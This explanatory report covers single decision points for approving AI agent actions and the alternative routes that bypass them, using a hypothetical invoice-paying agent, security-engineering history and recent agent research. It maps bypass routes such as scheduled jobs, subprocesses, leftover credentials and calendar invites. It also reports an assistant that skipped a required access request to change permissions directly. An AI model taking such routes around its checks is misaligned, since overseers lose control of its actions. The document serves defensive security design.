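# Single decision points for approving AI actions, and how alternative execution paths bypass them

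## What a single decision point is

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act through tools, so it can run commands, send messages and make payments as well as produce text. A single decision point controls an agent by sending every action of certain important kinds to one component. That component combines the results of written rules, checks by other models and human review into one verdict, and the action runs only if the verdict permits it. Security engineers worked out the main requirements for this design in the 1970s, for computers that many users shared. They also knew its weakness, which is that the component can decide every request correctly and still fail to control the system, because some actions may run without passing through it.

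A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by e-mail, compares each one with the purchase order in the accounting system and, if the two agree, requests a payment through the company's bank. It has tools for reading mail, reading and changing supplier records, submitting payments, and running commands on the machine where it keeps its files. A rule engine checks each proposed payment against written rules, such as a list of approved suppliers and a limit on the amount. A second language model reads the invoice and the agent's recent steps and estimates whether something is wrong. A finance officer reviews the payments that need human judgement.

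All three are *approvers*, meaning anything that judges a proposed action. The rule engine is a *policy engine*, a program that applies written rules and always gives the same answer for the same input. The second model is a *monitor*, meaning a classifier or language model that estimates whether an action is harmful or out of scope. A monitor may give a different answer when it judges the same action again, and so may a finance officer.

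### From the request to the effect

The language model only produces text. Some of that text is a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it calls the payment function with a supplier, an account number and an amount. The software around the model, its *harness*, turns the call into a command, a file operation or a network message. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes an agent as a program that runs in a loop, in which the model decides at each turn what to do next. The payment call is one turn of that loop.

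Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to databases, file systems and outside services. Microsoft describes the sequence in a post, current as of April 2026, about its Agent Governance Toolkit. A client program connects to a tool server and receives a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, then writes the arguments. The client sends the request to the server, which executes it. In the invoice case, the server would then contact the bank, and the bank would move the money. That transfer is the *effect*, the change the action makes in the world.

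No step in this sequence checks whether the payment is allowed. MCP specifies how a call is sent but, as Microsoft points out, has no built-in place for evaluating policy before the call executes. Somebody has to add that check, and it can go in several places. The harness can hold the call back before it is sent. A separate program, such as Microsoft's toolkit, can sit between the client and the tool server. The tool server can check before it acts, and a gateway in front of the bank can reject any payment that arrives without proof of approval. Generally, earlier checks have access to more of the agent's history, while later ones catch requests from more sources.

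An instruction in the model's prompt is not a check in this sense, because it relies on the model it is meant to control. In an internal Microsoft test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones, more than a quarter of the adversarial prompts led to a policy violation when written safety instructions were the agent's only safeguard. The test was small and Microsoft has a product to offer, but the reason for not counting prompt instructions as a check does not depend on the exact figure.

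Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, start from the same view. Their tool, FORGE, treats the agent as a black box that may attempt anything. Each attempted action is only a *candidate action* until a program outside the model has compared it with the policy, before any external effect. The tool call alone often doesn't contain enough information to judge the action. In their example, an e-mail is harmless if its text depends only on a public document but unsafe if it depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, although the call names the same function in both cases. Similarly, paying a known supplier's invoice for 4,000 euros is ordinary if the account number came from the company's records but suspect if it came from the body of a message, so the approvers need a record of where the number came from.

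The *decision point* is the component that turns the approvers' judgements into one verdict. The *enforcement point* is the component that allows or blocks the action according to that verdict. The decision point and all the enforcement points together make up the *checkpoint*. For the invoice agent, the decision point might be a small service that combines the answers of the rule engine, the monitor and the finance officer by a fixed rule. The enforcement point might be a few lines of code in the payment server that prevent it from contacting the bank without a permit.

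A *route* is any sequence of steps in the software that can produce an effect. The payment tool is one route to a payment. If an effect needs the checkpoint's verdict, any route that produces it without that verdict is an *alternative route*. An old scheduled job that makes the payments listed in a file is an alternative route if the agent can write to that file, even if nobody built the job to evade the checkpoint. The definition is based on the effect because the company wants to protect its money, and checking every call to the payment tool doesn't stop payments made by other routes.

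### The reference monitor

The requirements for such a checkpoint go back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a user with legitimate access who could run their own programs. A barrier around the machine does not stop someone who is already inside it, so Anderson concluded that the defence had to be in whatever controls the execution of programs. An AI agent is in much the same position as that user, since it has legitimate access and can often run programs.

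Anderson proposed the concept of a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. (This differs from the other sense of "monitor", a model that estimates harm.) The list can be drawn as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson distinguished the concept from the hardware and software that implement it, and he set three requirements for the implementation.

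A single decision point must be tamper-proof, because its decisions can't be trusted if somebody can alter it. If an agent can write files and run commands, its tools must not be able to change the policy, the decision point's code or the enforcement points. Palumbo and colleagues make this a condition of their guarantee by excluding any policy that would authorise the agent to change the policy itself or the state of the enforcing program.

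Programs must also always invoke the mechanism. Anderson pointed out that if the check lapses for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. His example was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read from or write to a device, and most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended the memory check. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which nobody could test completely.

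A tool server is rather like the operating system GCOS III. It acts on the agent's behalf, it may hold permissions that nobody would give the agent directly, and it may take further steps after the original call has been checked. Unless some check covers those steps, the server's code has to be trusted. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson did not exempt the operating system, the most privileged program on the machine, from checks.

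The mechanism must also be small enough that people can analyse and test it and know the analysis is complete. Otherwise, Anderson argued, nobody can tell whether the check works correctly in all cases or whether programs always invoke it.

The requirement that the mechanism be small is hard to apply to the invoice agent's approvers. A large language model is not small, and nobody can inspect a finance officer's judgement as they would inspect code. Anderson's mechanism looked up its answers, whereas a monitor has to estimate them. The checkpoint can still be small, since it is only the code that holds a payment, collects the judgements and releases or refuses the payment. Verifying that code can establish that no payment leaves by the guarded route without a permit, but not that the permits are wise. Palumbo and colleagues make a similar distinction. They trust the components that intercept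 actions, record influences and evaluate the policy, and they assume that the policy expresses what the user wants. Their guarantee therefore does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, *complete mediation*, adopts Anderson's demand for constant checking: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means that every attempt at a protected action is checked every time, whichever route it takes.

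They concluded that the check has to hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. The system also needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, because each permission belongs to a particular party. They added that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering an earlier answer. Suppose the company approves a supplier on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday. A checkpoint that still relies on Monday's answer will let a payment to that supplier through on Wednesday.

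Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why the property is hard to establish. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and to prove that a system meets it, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every threat. Ordinary use rarely reveals an error that opens an improper path, because people don't normally try such paths. A year of sound verdicts on the invoice agent's payments would be good evidence that the verdicts are reliable, but almost no evidence about whether the agent has another way to pay.

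"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Better approvers improve only the guard, but complete mediation, which requires checking every access, depends at least as much on the wall that blocks all other paths to the object.

Complete mediation does not require a single decision point. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the 1975 principles to agents and divides the checking among components. In its framework, AgentSandbox, one component controls what personal information a short-lived task agent receives, another examines the agent's traffic with outside services, and another filters its answers before they reach the user's long-lived agent. The aim is to check every flow, though no single component makes all the decisions.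 Nor does a single decision point guarantee complete mediation. A company may send every call to its payment tool through one decision service and leave a second route to the bank unchecked. Such a system tends to mislead people because it looks orderly.

### Deciding and enforcing

Access-control standards separate the component that decides whether to allow an action from the component that enforces the decision. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for writing and evaluating access policies, defines a policy decision point, which evaluates the applicable policy and returns a decision, and a policy enforcement point, which requests decisions and carries them out. Its glossary traces the terms to joint work by two other standards groups and matches them to an older pair in an ISO standard, the "access decision function"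 and the "access enforcement function". This report uses "decision point" slightly more broadly than OASIS does, because an agent's decision point takes in judgements from monitors and people as well as written policy.

XACML names two further parts that any real system needs in some form. A policy administration point is where somebody creates the policy. A policy information point supplies facts for the decision; for the invoice agent, the accounting system would do this by reporting whether a supplier is on the approved list. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2019), Special Publication 800-162 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these facts as attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the surroundings. In a payment, the subject is the agent, the object is the company's bank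 account, the operation is a transfer of a certain amount, and the surroundings might include the time of day.

The NIST guide divides the work in the same way. CyberDefenders' *Attribute-Based Access Control (ABAC)*, a glossary entry, explains that the decision point makes the decisions without touching the resource, while the enforcement point only intercepts requests and enforces those decisions. One decision point can then serve many enforcement points, and a policy change need not require changing each of them.

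An XACML decision can be permit, deny, indeterminate or not applicable. The last two neither allow nor refuse the action, so the enforcement point needs a rule for them. If it refuses the action when the checkpoint cannot give a verdict, it *fails closed*, and if it allows the action, it *fails open*. The OASIS standard allows for both kinds of enforcement point. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred designs in which access requires a positive permission, because a mistake in such a design tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed. An XACML decision can also carry obligations, which are operations that the enforcement point should perform when it carries out the decision. For example, the company might oblige the payment server to record every payment it releases.

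Separating the decision point from the enforcement point creates two components to verify and a message between them. If the enforcement point ignores a refusal, or accepts a permit that the decision point never issued, an action can run without approval even when the decision point works correctly. OASIS lists message insertion, deletion, modification and replay among the threats to an XACML system.

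### One verdict for each action

A decision point is "single" when each action has exactly one verdict that counts and every enforcement point acts on that verdict. The company may still run ten copies of its decision service on different machines for speed and reliability, and the same service may answer requests from enforcement points in the payment server, the mail server and the program that runs commands.

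The copies remain one decision point only if they work from the same policy and facts, and if one copy's verdict on a payment binds the others. A copy with last week's supplier list is in effect a second decision point, and the warning about remembered answers applies to it. The second condition matters because the approvers include a monitor and a finance officer, who may not always give the same answer, so a refused payment could otherwise be resubmitted to other copies until one approved it. The condition would hardly matter if every approver were a policy engine, since the answer would always be the same.

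The verdict is *canonical* in the sense that it is the official one. The finance officer's approval is an input to it and does not release the money by itself. Actions also have a *canonical form*, a single standard description into which each request is translated before it is judged. The same payment might appear as a tool call, a command or a line in a batch file, and if the decision point cannot recognise these as one action, it may give that action several verdicts. In XACML, a component called the context handler does the translation, converting requests from their native format and converting the decisions back.

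What counts as one action can be unclear. If a large invoice is split into three payments, each below the limit, a rule engine that checks one payment at a time can permit all three and be right about each. Microsoft acknowledges this limitation in its own toolkit, which returns allow, deny or require approval for each call but does not yet evaluate permitted calls together as a sequence. ("Require approval" leaves the decision open until a person answers.) FORGE can in principle handle split payments better because its policies can refer to earlier events, but somebody still has to write the rule that adds up the payments.

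The contrasting design leaves approval to each tool. The payment tool limits amounts, the mail tool has a list of permitted recipients, and the command tool requires a person to click a button. Each check may be sensible, but an auditor who wants to know whether the agent can pay a supplier who is not on the approved list has no single place to look. Anderson made the same complaint about the operating systems of his day, arguing that when developers apply security techniques ad hoc, there is no way to determine whether every part that needs a control has one. His plan called for identifying all the access-control functions and collecting them in one place. Steinder and Franke find the same problem in current agent frameworks, where one framework's tools cannot audit an authorisation policy written for another.

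Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles provides a serious argument against a single decision point. It is to minimise the mechanism that all users share and depend on, since a shared mechanism can leak information between users and has to satisfy every one of them. All the tools share a single decision point, so an error in it can affect any of them. But Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, and treated a violation as a reason for careful review rather than proof of a fault. The principle therefore seems a good reason to keep the shared part small, as Anderson also wanted, but a weaker reason to hand approval back to the tools. The tools can still keep their own checks and refuse a payment that the decision point has permitted, but they may never release one that it has refused or has not seen.

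## Finding the routes that avoid the checkpoint

An auditor checking whether an agent can avoid its checkpoint does better to list the protected effects first and then look for every route to each of them. Starting from the harness's existing list of tools would miss scheduled jobs and other programs that act without a tool call, and a tool's name is often a poor guide to what the tool can change.

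For the invoice agent, the list might start with money leaving the company's account, company information reaching an outsider, and the loss of accounting records. None of these descriptions mentions a tool. The list should also include changes to anything the approvers rely on, such as the policy and the register of approved suppliers. If the agent can add a supplier to the register, it can get genuine approval for a payment that nobody wanted. That payment still goes through the checkpoint, so a search for payment routes that avoid it would not reveal the problem.

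In *Beyond Sensitive APIs*, Deng, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a reason to distrust lists of dangerous functions. They examined 1,750 apps that manufacturers install on Android phones. Earlier analyses had searched for calls to listed sensitive functions, leaving ordinary database functions off the list to avoid false alarms. But an ordinary database function becomes sensitive when the database holds private messages. Deng and colleagues looked at the data as well as the function and reported 819 insufficiently protected paths, 42.1% of which exposed private data through ordinary database functions. They checked 492 of the paths by hand and confirmed 95.1% of those. The invoice agent's tool for changing supplier records looks just as ordinary, but it can change a bank account as well as a phone number.

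After listing the effects, the auditor traces each one backwards, starting with the system that makes the final change. For a payment, that system is the bank, which acts on certain instructions, perhaps a request that carries the company's credential or a login to the bank's website. The auditor then finds which programs hold that credential, what starts them, and which files, records and queues they read. Each branch of the search ends when it reaches something that the agent can neither start nor change.

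Working backwards matters most when the agent can run commands. Nobody can list all the programs such an agent might write, but there are only a few ways for any of them to instruct the bank. Listing these last steps is not quite enough, because a program that properly obtains a verdict may later take its account number from a record that the agent can edit. For each step, the auditor has to find out both who can start it and who can change what it reads.

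### The closure test

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, give this search a definite end point. Their system, SpecHarness, holds an agent to the written requirements of its task. It promises to prevent a forbidden action only if the action is *closed*, which they define as follows (with the names slightly shortened):

Closed(a, H) = 1 ⇔ ∀π ∈ AvailPaths(H): π ∼ a ⇒ Governed(π, a) ∨ Denied(π)

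Here *a* is an action in its canonical form, *H* is the environment that executes and observes the agent's actions, and AvailPaths(*H*) is the set of all execution paths available in *H*. A path *π* is what the previous section called a route, and *π* ∼ *a* means that *π* can produce an effect equivalent to that of *a*. An action is closed only if every available path that can produce an equivalent effect is either governed by the action's authorisation or denied by the system.

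A path is "governed" only if the system treats it as an instance of *a* and puts it through the authorisation procedure for *a*. Other checks do not count. For example, if the records tool verifies that a new account number has the right number of digits, it checks a change to a record without anyone deciding whether to authorise a payment.

The paper's appendix restates closure as the condition that no reachable path both produces the effect and bypasses the authorisation. The test is demanding because a single open path refutes closure, while finding governed paths establishes it only if the list of paths is complete. If a closed action falls under a rule that can block it, and the authorisation procedure returns anything other than "allow", whether a refusal or "unclear", then the action is stopped and no available path can produce the effect outside that procedure.

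The test's result depends on which effects count as equivalent, and this has to be decided beforehand. If the company counts only a payment of exactly the same amount to the same account, two payments of 2,000 euros would not be a route to a payment of 4,000. If it counts anything that might lead to a payment, an e-mail asking the bookkeeper to pay is also a route, and the company could never close every route around the checkpoint. A workable choice is to count every sequence of software steps that moves money out of the company's account, whatever the amount, and to protect outgoing e-mail as a separate effect.

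Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as their graph of the tools, wrappers, subprocess interfaces and file stores that the agent can reach. It does not cover undeclared channels, effects that the system cannot observe, or trusted components that an attacker has taken over. SpecHarness also does not guarantee that it will prevent an action that fails the test. If the channel is safely isolated, the system inspects the result afterwards, and otherwise the action stays outside its strict enforcement. Later inspection may be acceptable for a file in a sandbox, but it is not much use for a bank transfer.

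Closure is also specific to a configuration. When somebody installs a plugin or gives the agent a new permission, AvailPaths(*H*) grows, and a previously closed action may become open.

### Applying the test to a payment

Let *a* be the payment of a 4,000-euro invoice to a known supplier. An auditor of the hypothetical company might find five routes to this payment by working backwards from the bank.

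| Route to the payment | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool | The payment server requests a verdict before it contacts the bank | Governed |
| The bank's website | The bank requires a code from the finance officer's phone | Denied |
| The old scheduled job | It pays whatever a certain file lists, and the agent can write to the file | Open |
| A command that contacts the bank | The agent's machine still holds a bank credential from an earlier trial | Open |
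| A change of bank details before a scheduled payment | The records tool checks only the format of the account number | Open |

Three routes are open here, and a single open route is enough to make Closed(*a*, *H*) equal 0. All three approvers work only on the first route.

The change of bank details is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the checkpoint approves the payment on Monday for release on Friday. The scheduled payment stores the supplier's identifier, and the payment server looks up the account number when it pays. On Wednesday the agent receives an email claiming that the supplier has changed banks, so it updates the supplier's record. On Friday the payment server looks up the new account number and sends the approved payment there.

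The agent paid 4,000 euros to the new account, and nobody had judged that payment. Every component still worked as intended, because the payment call had been approved and the agent had permission to edit the record. An auditor who followed calls to the payment tool would find one approved call and stop there.

Under the closure test, the company can repair this in two ways. It can govern the route by requiring the same authorisation for a change to a supplier's bank details as for a payment to the new account. Or it can deny the route by removing the agent's permission to edit that field. (Locking the account number at approval would make the later edit harmless, provided that the payment server uses the approved number.) Denial is simpler, but when suppliers change banks, somebody will have to update their details by hand.

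### Old entry points and checks in the interface

Alternative routes come in a few recurring kinds, and the cause usually suggests where to look. An old entry point often remains in place after a checkpoint is added because other programs still call it. For example, Zeph's *policy_gate.rs* (2026), a source file from an open-source agent, defines a component that compares each tool call with written rules before passing it on. Two older methods accept unstructured text with no field that identifies the tool, so the rules have nothing to match. According to the file's comments, these methods bypass the policy and remain only for backward compatibility.

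In the code, however, both methods return an error, because the component exists only when the policy is on, and a test in the same file confirms the refusal. The comments still describe the old route as open, so an auditor who relied on them would report a gap that doesn't exist. It is just as easy, and worse, to miss a real gap because a comment describes a check that a later change has removed. The refusal in Zeph also applies only to calls that go through this component. The component wraps an inner one that does the actual work, and any code with direct access to the inner one would bypass both the rules and the refusal.

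Other gaps arise when developers put the check only in the user interface, hiding a button instead of refusing the request. Amazon Quick, a business intelligence service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets administrators restrict who may use its AI chat agents. The security firm Fog Security found that for a period in early 2026 the service applied this restriction only in the interface, so its servers still answered users whose access an administrator had turned off (Help Net Security, *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents*, 2026).

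Fog Security reported the problem on 4 March, and AWS completed the fix on 12 March. AWS rated the severity as "none" and told Help Net Security that no customer data had been at risk. Fog Security saw no access between customer accounts, but its founder replied that administrators had relied on a control that did not work and should have been told. He seems to have the stronger argument about control. AWS's general access policies do not apply to individual features inside Quick, so administrators who wanted to block the chat agents had no other control to use.

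In that case, a person bypassed the screen. An agent normally calls the service directly and may never load the screen, so a check that exists only in the interface does not restrict it.

### Another tool with the same effect

Two tools can produce the same effect but pass through different checks, usually because somebody wrote the approval rule with one tool in mind. *Metis* (2026), which describes a layer that checks an agent's tool calls as the agent runs, concludes that such a layer must report which routes to an effect it covers.

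Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the example of a company that requires a person's approval before its AI office assistant sends e-mail to an outsider. The assistant instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar system sends that person an invitation with the meeting's details. Information has left the company, but the e-mail rule never applied. The assistant may not have been trying to evade the rule, since an invitation may have been the natural way to do the task.

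Tallam's remedy is to tie approval to a *capability*, a power that an action requires, instead of to the name of a tool. The rule then covers every action that requires the capability "transmit-external". E-mailing an outsider and sending an outsider a meeting invitation both require it, so the agent has to wait for approval in both cases. The invoice company could define a capability for directing money to an account, which would be required both for a payment and for a change to a supplier's bank details.

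Somebody still has to notice that a calendar invitation can send information outside the company. The label also has to depend on the call's arguments, such as the recipients, because an invitation to a colleague sends nothing outside. If the label is missing, the rule misses the action just as it did before. Labels do divide the work better, because the person who adds a tool answers a short list of questions about it once, whereas under rules that name tools, everyone who writes a policy has to remember every tool. Labels also suit narrow tools better than general ones. A tool that runs arbitrary commands may require any capability, so the company must either require approval for every command or limit what the commands can reach.

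Tallam argues for the design mainly from its structure. The measurements come from an implementation of the policy engine's core, and the full system has not yet been tested with live agents. The claim that the design covers every point applies to the agent's own sequence of planning and acting, which does not include a scheduled job that belongs to another department.

Capabilities can help only when an action reaches the decision point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, found that 31 of 89 known flaws remained exploitable under strict approval settings in eight agents, because some execution paths never checked the policy and some policies omitted the operation. Tying approval to capabilities can fix the omissions, but it doesn't help when a path never checks the policy, as is the case for most of the remaining kinds of route.

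### Subprocesses, plugins and sub-agents

A checkpoint that examines tool calls receives the request to run a program, but it doesn't monitor what the program does next. The invoice agent might ask to run a script that sorts invoice files. The script can start a second program, which typically inherits the first program's permissions and any credentials in its environment. If the second program contacts the bank to make a payment, the payment goes through even though the checkpoint approved only a sorting job. Li and colleagues' audit found more open paths through subprocesses than in any other category.

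Plugins cause gaps because they arrive after somebody has set up the checkpoint. In many harnesses, a developer connects each tool to the checkpoint by wrapping it in a piece of code that requests a verdict, and a new tool works perfectly well without its wrapper. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proposes a repair for approval controls in agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build harnesses, and is frank about this dependence. It treats complete mediation as an assumption, and acknowledges that one unwrapped tool avoids a gate at the wrapper layer. (It adds a barrier in the operating system, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed.)

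A sub-agent is an agent to which the main agent hands part of its task. It has its own loop and often its own tools, so the harness has to attach the checkpoint to it separately. But it tends to receive the main agent's credentials by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) models what it takes to be common practice, in which the main agent receives one broad credential and passes it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools, and the agent's own reasoning determines what is permissible. By default, three of the four frameworks it compared supplied none of the controls it looked for. The fourth, MCP, supplied some, but its authorisation model neither narrows the authority at each handover nor records the chain of agents through which the authority passed.

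*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reaches a similar result for a partly different set of frameworks. In the default paths it audited in LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, the developer who assembles the system is responsible for deciding whether a particular call with particular arguments is permissible. *Delegation Without Trust* points out that none of the frameworks it examined claims to be an authorisation system, so it would be unfair to call this a defect. Problems arise when a developer assumes that a framework that validates the form of each call also checks whether the agent is allowed to make it.

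### Background jobs, retries and held credentials

Background jobs are often older than the agent. The scheduled job at the invoice company has paid suppliers from a file for years, and it was reasonably safe while only two accountants could write to that file. Then somebody gave the agent access to the folder. The job itself didn't change, so a review of changes to the payment software would have found nothing. The auditor therefore has to check what the agent can write to as well as what it can call.

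Retries create a smaller version of the same gap. Suppose the payment server obtains a permit and sends a payment, but the bank doesn't answer in time. The server queues the request, and another program resends it an hour later. If that program doesn't return to the checkpoint, it reuses the earlier approval, which complete mediation does not allow. A call that waits for a user's confirmation can create a similar gap, because it may resume through a different function from the one that received it. Zeph has a separate method for confirmed calls but applies the written rules there too, so a user's confirmation does not replace the policy.

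An agent may also hold a credential that works without any tool, usually because a broad credential was the quickest way to get a demonstration working or because somebody left one in a configuration file. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a product leader describes testing an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

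This is only one anecdote, but it shows that attackers are not the only ones who look for these routes. An agent trying to finish a task will try whatever seems likely to work, including routes that the staff have forgotten. The author proposes that a separate service hold the powerful credential, out of the agent's view, and that the application recognise the agent and refuse the change.

### Why gaps are common

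Even careful developers should expect gaps if they maintain many routes separately. If there are *n* routes, and each has a probability *p* of lacking its check, the probability of at least one gap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 routes independently has a 3% chance of missing the check, the chance that at least one misses it is 46%. With 5 routes it is 14%. To reduce the chance to 5% with 20 routes, the developers would have to cut the chance of a missing check to about 0.26% per route, or roughly one in 390. Removing routes is likely to be easier than being that careful.

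The 3% is illustrative, and the formula assumes that routes are independent, meaning that a missing check on one makes a missing check on another neither more nor less likely. Real routes seldom are. If one developer copied ten of them from the same template, they will tend to all have the check or all lack it. This lowers the chance of having any gap. In the extreme case, where all 20 routes have the check or all lack it, that chance is 3%, but a single mistake leaves every route unchecked.

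Using a single decision point means deliberately accepting this trade for the judgement, since all routes share the same policy and approvers, but not for the request that leads to it. Each route still needs its own line of code to request a verdict and wait for it, and a developer can forget that line on any route. The arithmetic therefore still applies unless the routes also pass through a shared enforcement point.

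Routes also tend to accumulate. A developer who adds an import function or a plugin sees right away whether it works, but a missing check produces no error. Old routes stay because removing one may break something that somebody still uses.

### The same gaps in older software

Software engineers had names for these gaps well before anyone built agents on language models. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Its entry CWE-288 covers products that require users to prove their identity on one path but not on another. CWE-424 more broadly covers any failure to protect all the paths to a restricted function or resource. It is usually the better fit for agents, because an agent on an alternative route has often proved its identity but received no decision on its action. Help Net Security matches the Amazon Quick flaw to a third entry, CWE-862, which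 covers a missing authorisation check. That entry describes the fault on the unguarded path but leaves out its relation to the guarded path, which CWE-424 covers.

Android provides the best evidence of how often such gaps occur, because its permission checks are scattered across a very large codebase. *Kratos* (Shao, Ott et al., 2016) describes three code paths that can end a phone call. One checks for the permission that the documentation says an app needs, another checks for a different permission, and the third has no check. An auditor who examined only the documented path would have found nothing wrong.

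*AceDroid* (2018) notes that it is hard to tell whether a resource has the right protection, because there is no authoritative list of the checks that ought to exist. It therefore compares the checks on different routes to the same resource and treats any disagreement as a possible flaw. Researchers had earlier used this approach on the Linux kernel to find missing calls to the kernel's security checks, according to *ACMiner* (Gorski, Andow and colleagues, 2019). The approach assumes that developers are not malicious and get most checks right, so the exception is probably a mistake.

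Gorski and colleagues automated the comparison for Android 7.1.1. Their program, ACMiner, starts from each function that an app can call in a system service and looks for conditions that lead to a security error. It uses these conditions, with some help from a human expert, to work out what authorisation checks look like in Android's code. It then collects the set of checks for each function, compares the sets within a service, and reports checks that seem to be missing. In one case, two functions did almost the same job of reporting restrictions on a user, but only one verified that the caller had permission to manage users.

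ACMiner found checks in 1,995 of 4,004 such functions and inconsistencies in 246. Manual review of the 246 identified 28 vulnerabilities, 7 of which ordinary apps might have been able to exploit. That is about 1.4 vulnerabilities for every 100 functions with checks. If each of 20 independent routes had a 1.4% chance of a gap, the chance of at least one gap would be about 25%. The comparison is loose, since many of the 28 were of little consequence, but the method also misses gaps that don't show up as inconsistencies. Still, it suggests that the 3% in the earlier calculation is not absurd for software that receives less scrutiny than Android.

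Some gaps appear between layers. Android runs on top of Linux, which has its own file permissions. In *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform*, Gorski (2020) found 12 functions in Android 9 that improperly gave callers access to files that Linux protected. Linux's rules didn't stop this because the functions ran with more authority than their callers had. A tool server that holds a company's credentials can similarly give an agent access that the agent's own permissions don't allow.

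*A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* (Christan, 2026) reports 120 evaluations on Android 17. In 97 of them, the behaviour differed from what the documentation or design suggested. Tests on a device confirmed 54 of these as gaps, and missing authorisation was among the most common patterns. Christan chose places where gaps seemed likely, so these figures do not give an overall rate. Protection held in 8 of 29 evaluations of components that share data and 4 of 14 evaluations of background services, but in none of the 27 evaluations of screens that other apps can open. It held mostly where Android itself supplies a way to check each request. Given how the cases were chosen, this is only weak evidence that developers omit a check less often when they do not have to write it themselves.

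Comparison is also worth trying on agents, which have few enough routes to compare by hand. For each protected effect, the auditor lists the routes in a table with the checks on each. At the invoice company, the table would clearly show that the payment tool has three approvers and the scheduled job has none. But comparison cannot detect a mistake that all the routes share. If the company can change bank details through the records tool or through a spreadsheet import, and neither treats the account number as sensitive, the table will show no difference between them. The auditor will see that both are open only after listing the redirection of money as a protected effect.

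## Placing the checkpoint and closing the other routes

The invoice company's auditor found three open routes to a payment. The company could repair them one at a time, but the number of repairs depends on where it puts the enforcement point. A check in the payment tool covers one route to the bank. A check at the bank would cover all five routes, but the bank doesn't see the invoices, so it can't tell a good payment from a bad one. There are five usual places for the check, and a company can use several together because one decision point can serve many enforcement points.

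| Place | What it can see of the action's meaning | Routes it covers | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper or hook in the harness | The tool, its arguments, the task and the steps that led to the call | Calls through functions that developers have wrapped | The harness and everyone who adds a tool to it |
| Gateway between agent and tools | The tool, its arguments and the user's identity | Calls that go through the gateway | The gateway, the tool servers behind it, and the absence of another connection to them |
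| The operating system's calls | Files, programs and network addresses, but little of the purpose | What programs do on the confined machine, including scripts the agent writes | The kernel and the program that judges the calls |
| The network exit | Destinations, and the content of requests if it can decrypt them | Whatever leaves the machine over the network | The firewall, the proxy and any destination exempt from checks |
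| The service that owns the resource | The exact change and the account that requests it | Every route to that resource, from any machine | The service and its way of identifying callers |

### Purpose and coverage

A check on tool calls works with the model's own request. When the invoice agent calls the payment function, the harness has the supplier, the amount, the account number and usually the task that led to the call. But the harness has only what the model declares, which doesn't include what a script does once it is running.

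A *system call* is a request from a running program to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. Programs need system calls for nearly everything they do outside their own memory, so a check at this level also covers the script. But a system call doesn't include the purpose of the action. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear at this level as a connection to some address. Paying a supplier and paying a stranger would also both appear as a connection to the bank.

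Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, regard tool-call policies and system-level policies as complementary. A tool-call policy can state what each argument means, such as which is the recipient and which is the text, whereas a system-level policy can refer only to paths, destinations and the values a program sends.

Missing context is easier to make up for than missing coverage. A company can pass information about the task down to a check on system calls, as AgentBouncer does, but better approvers can't review actions that never reach them. This is a good reason to secure coverage at a low level first and then add information about the task.

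### In the harness: FORGE

FORGE enforces its policy inside the harness. Palumbo and colleagues wrap the functions that pass on tool calls in LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit and a smaller framework called Langroid. Each wrapper suspends the call, sends a description of it to the policy engine and continues only if the engine approves it. They also wrap two common Python libraries for web requests, so a tool that uses them to contact a website directly still needs the engine's approval.

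From this position, FORGE can record every message and tool result that the model received before it made a request, and it treats all of them as possible influences. This may cause unnecessary refusals, but leaving out a real influence could hide information that the policy needs. As Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge, FORGE doesn't cover code that opens a network connection without the wrapped libraries. Anybody who can edit the harness can also remove a wrapper.

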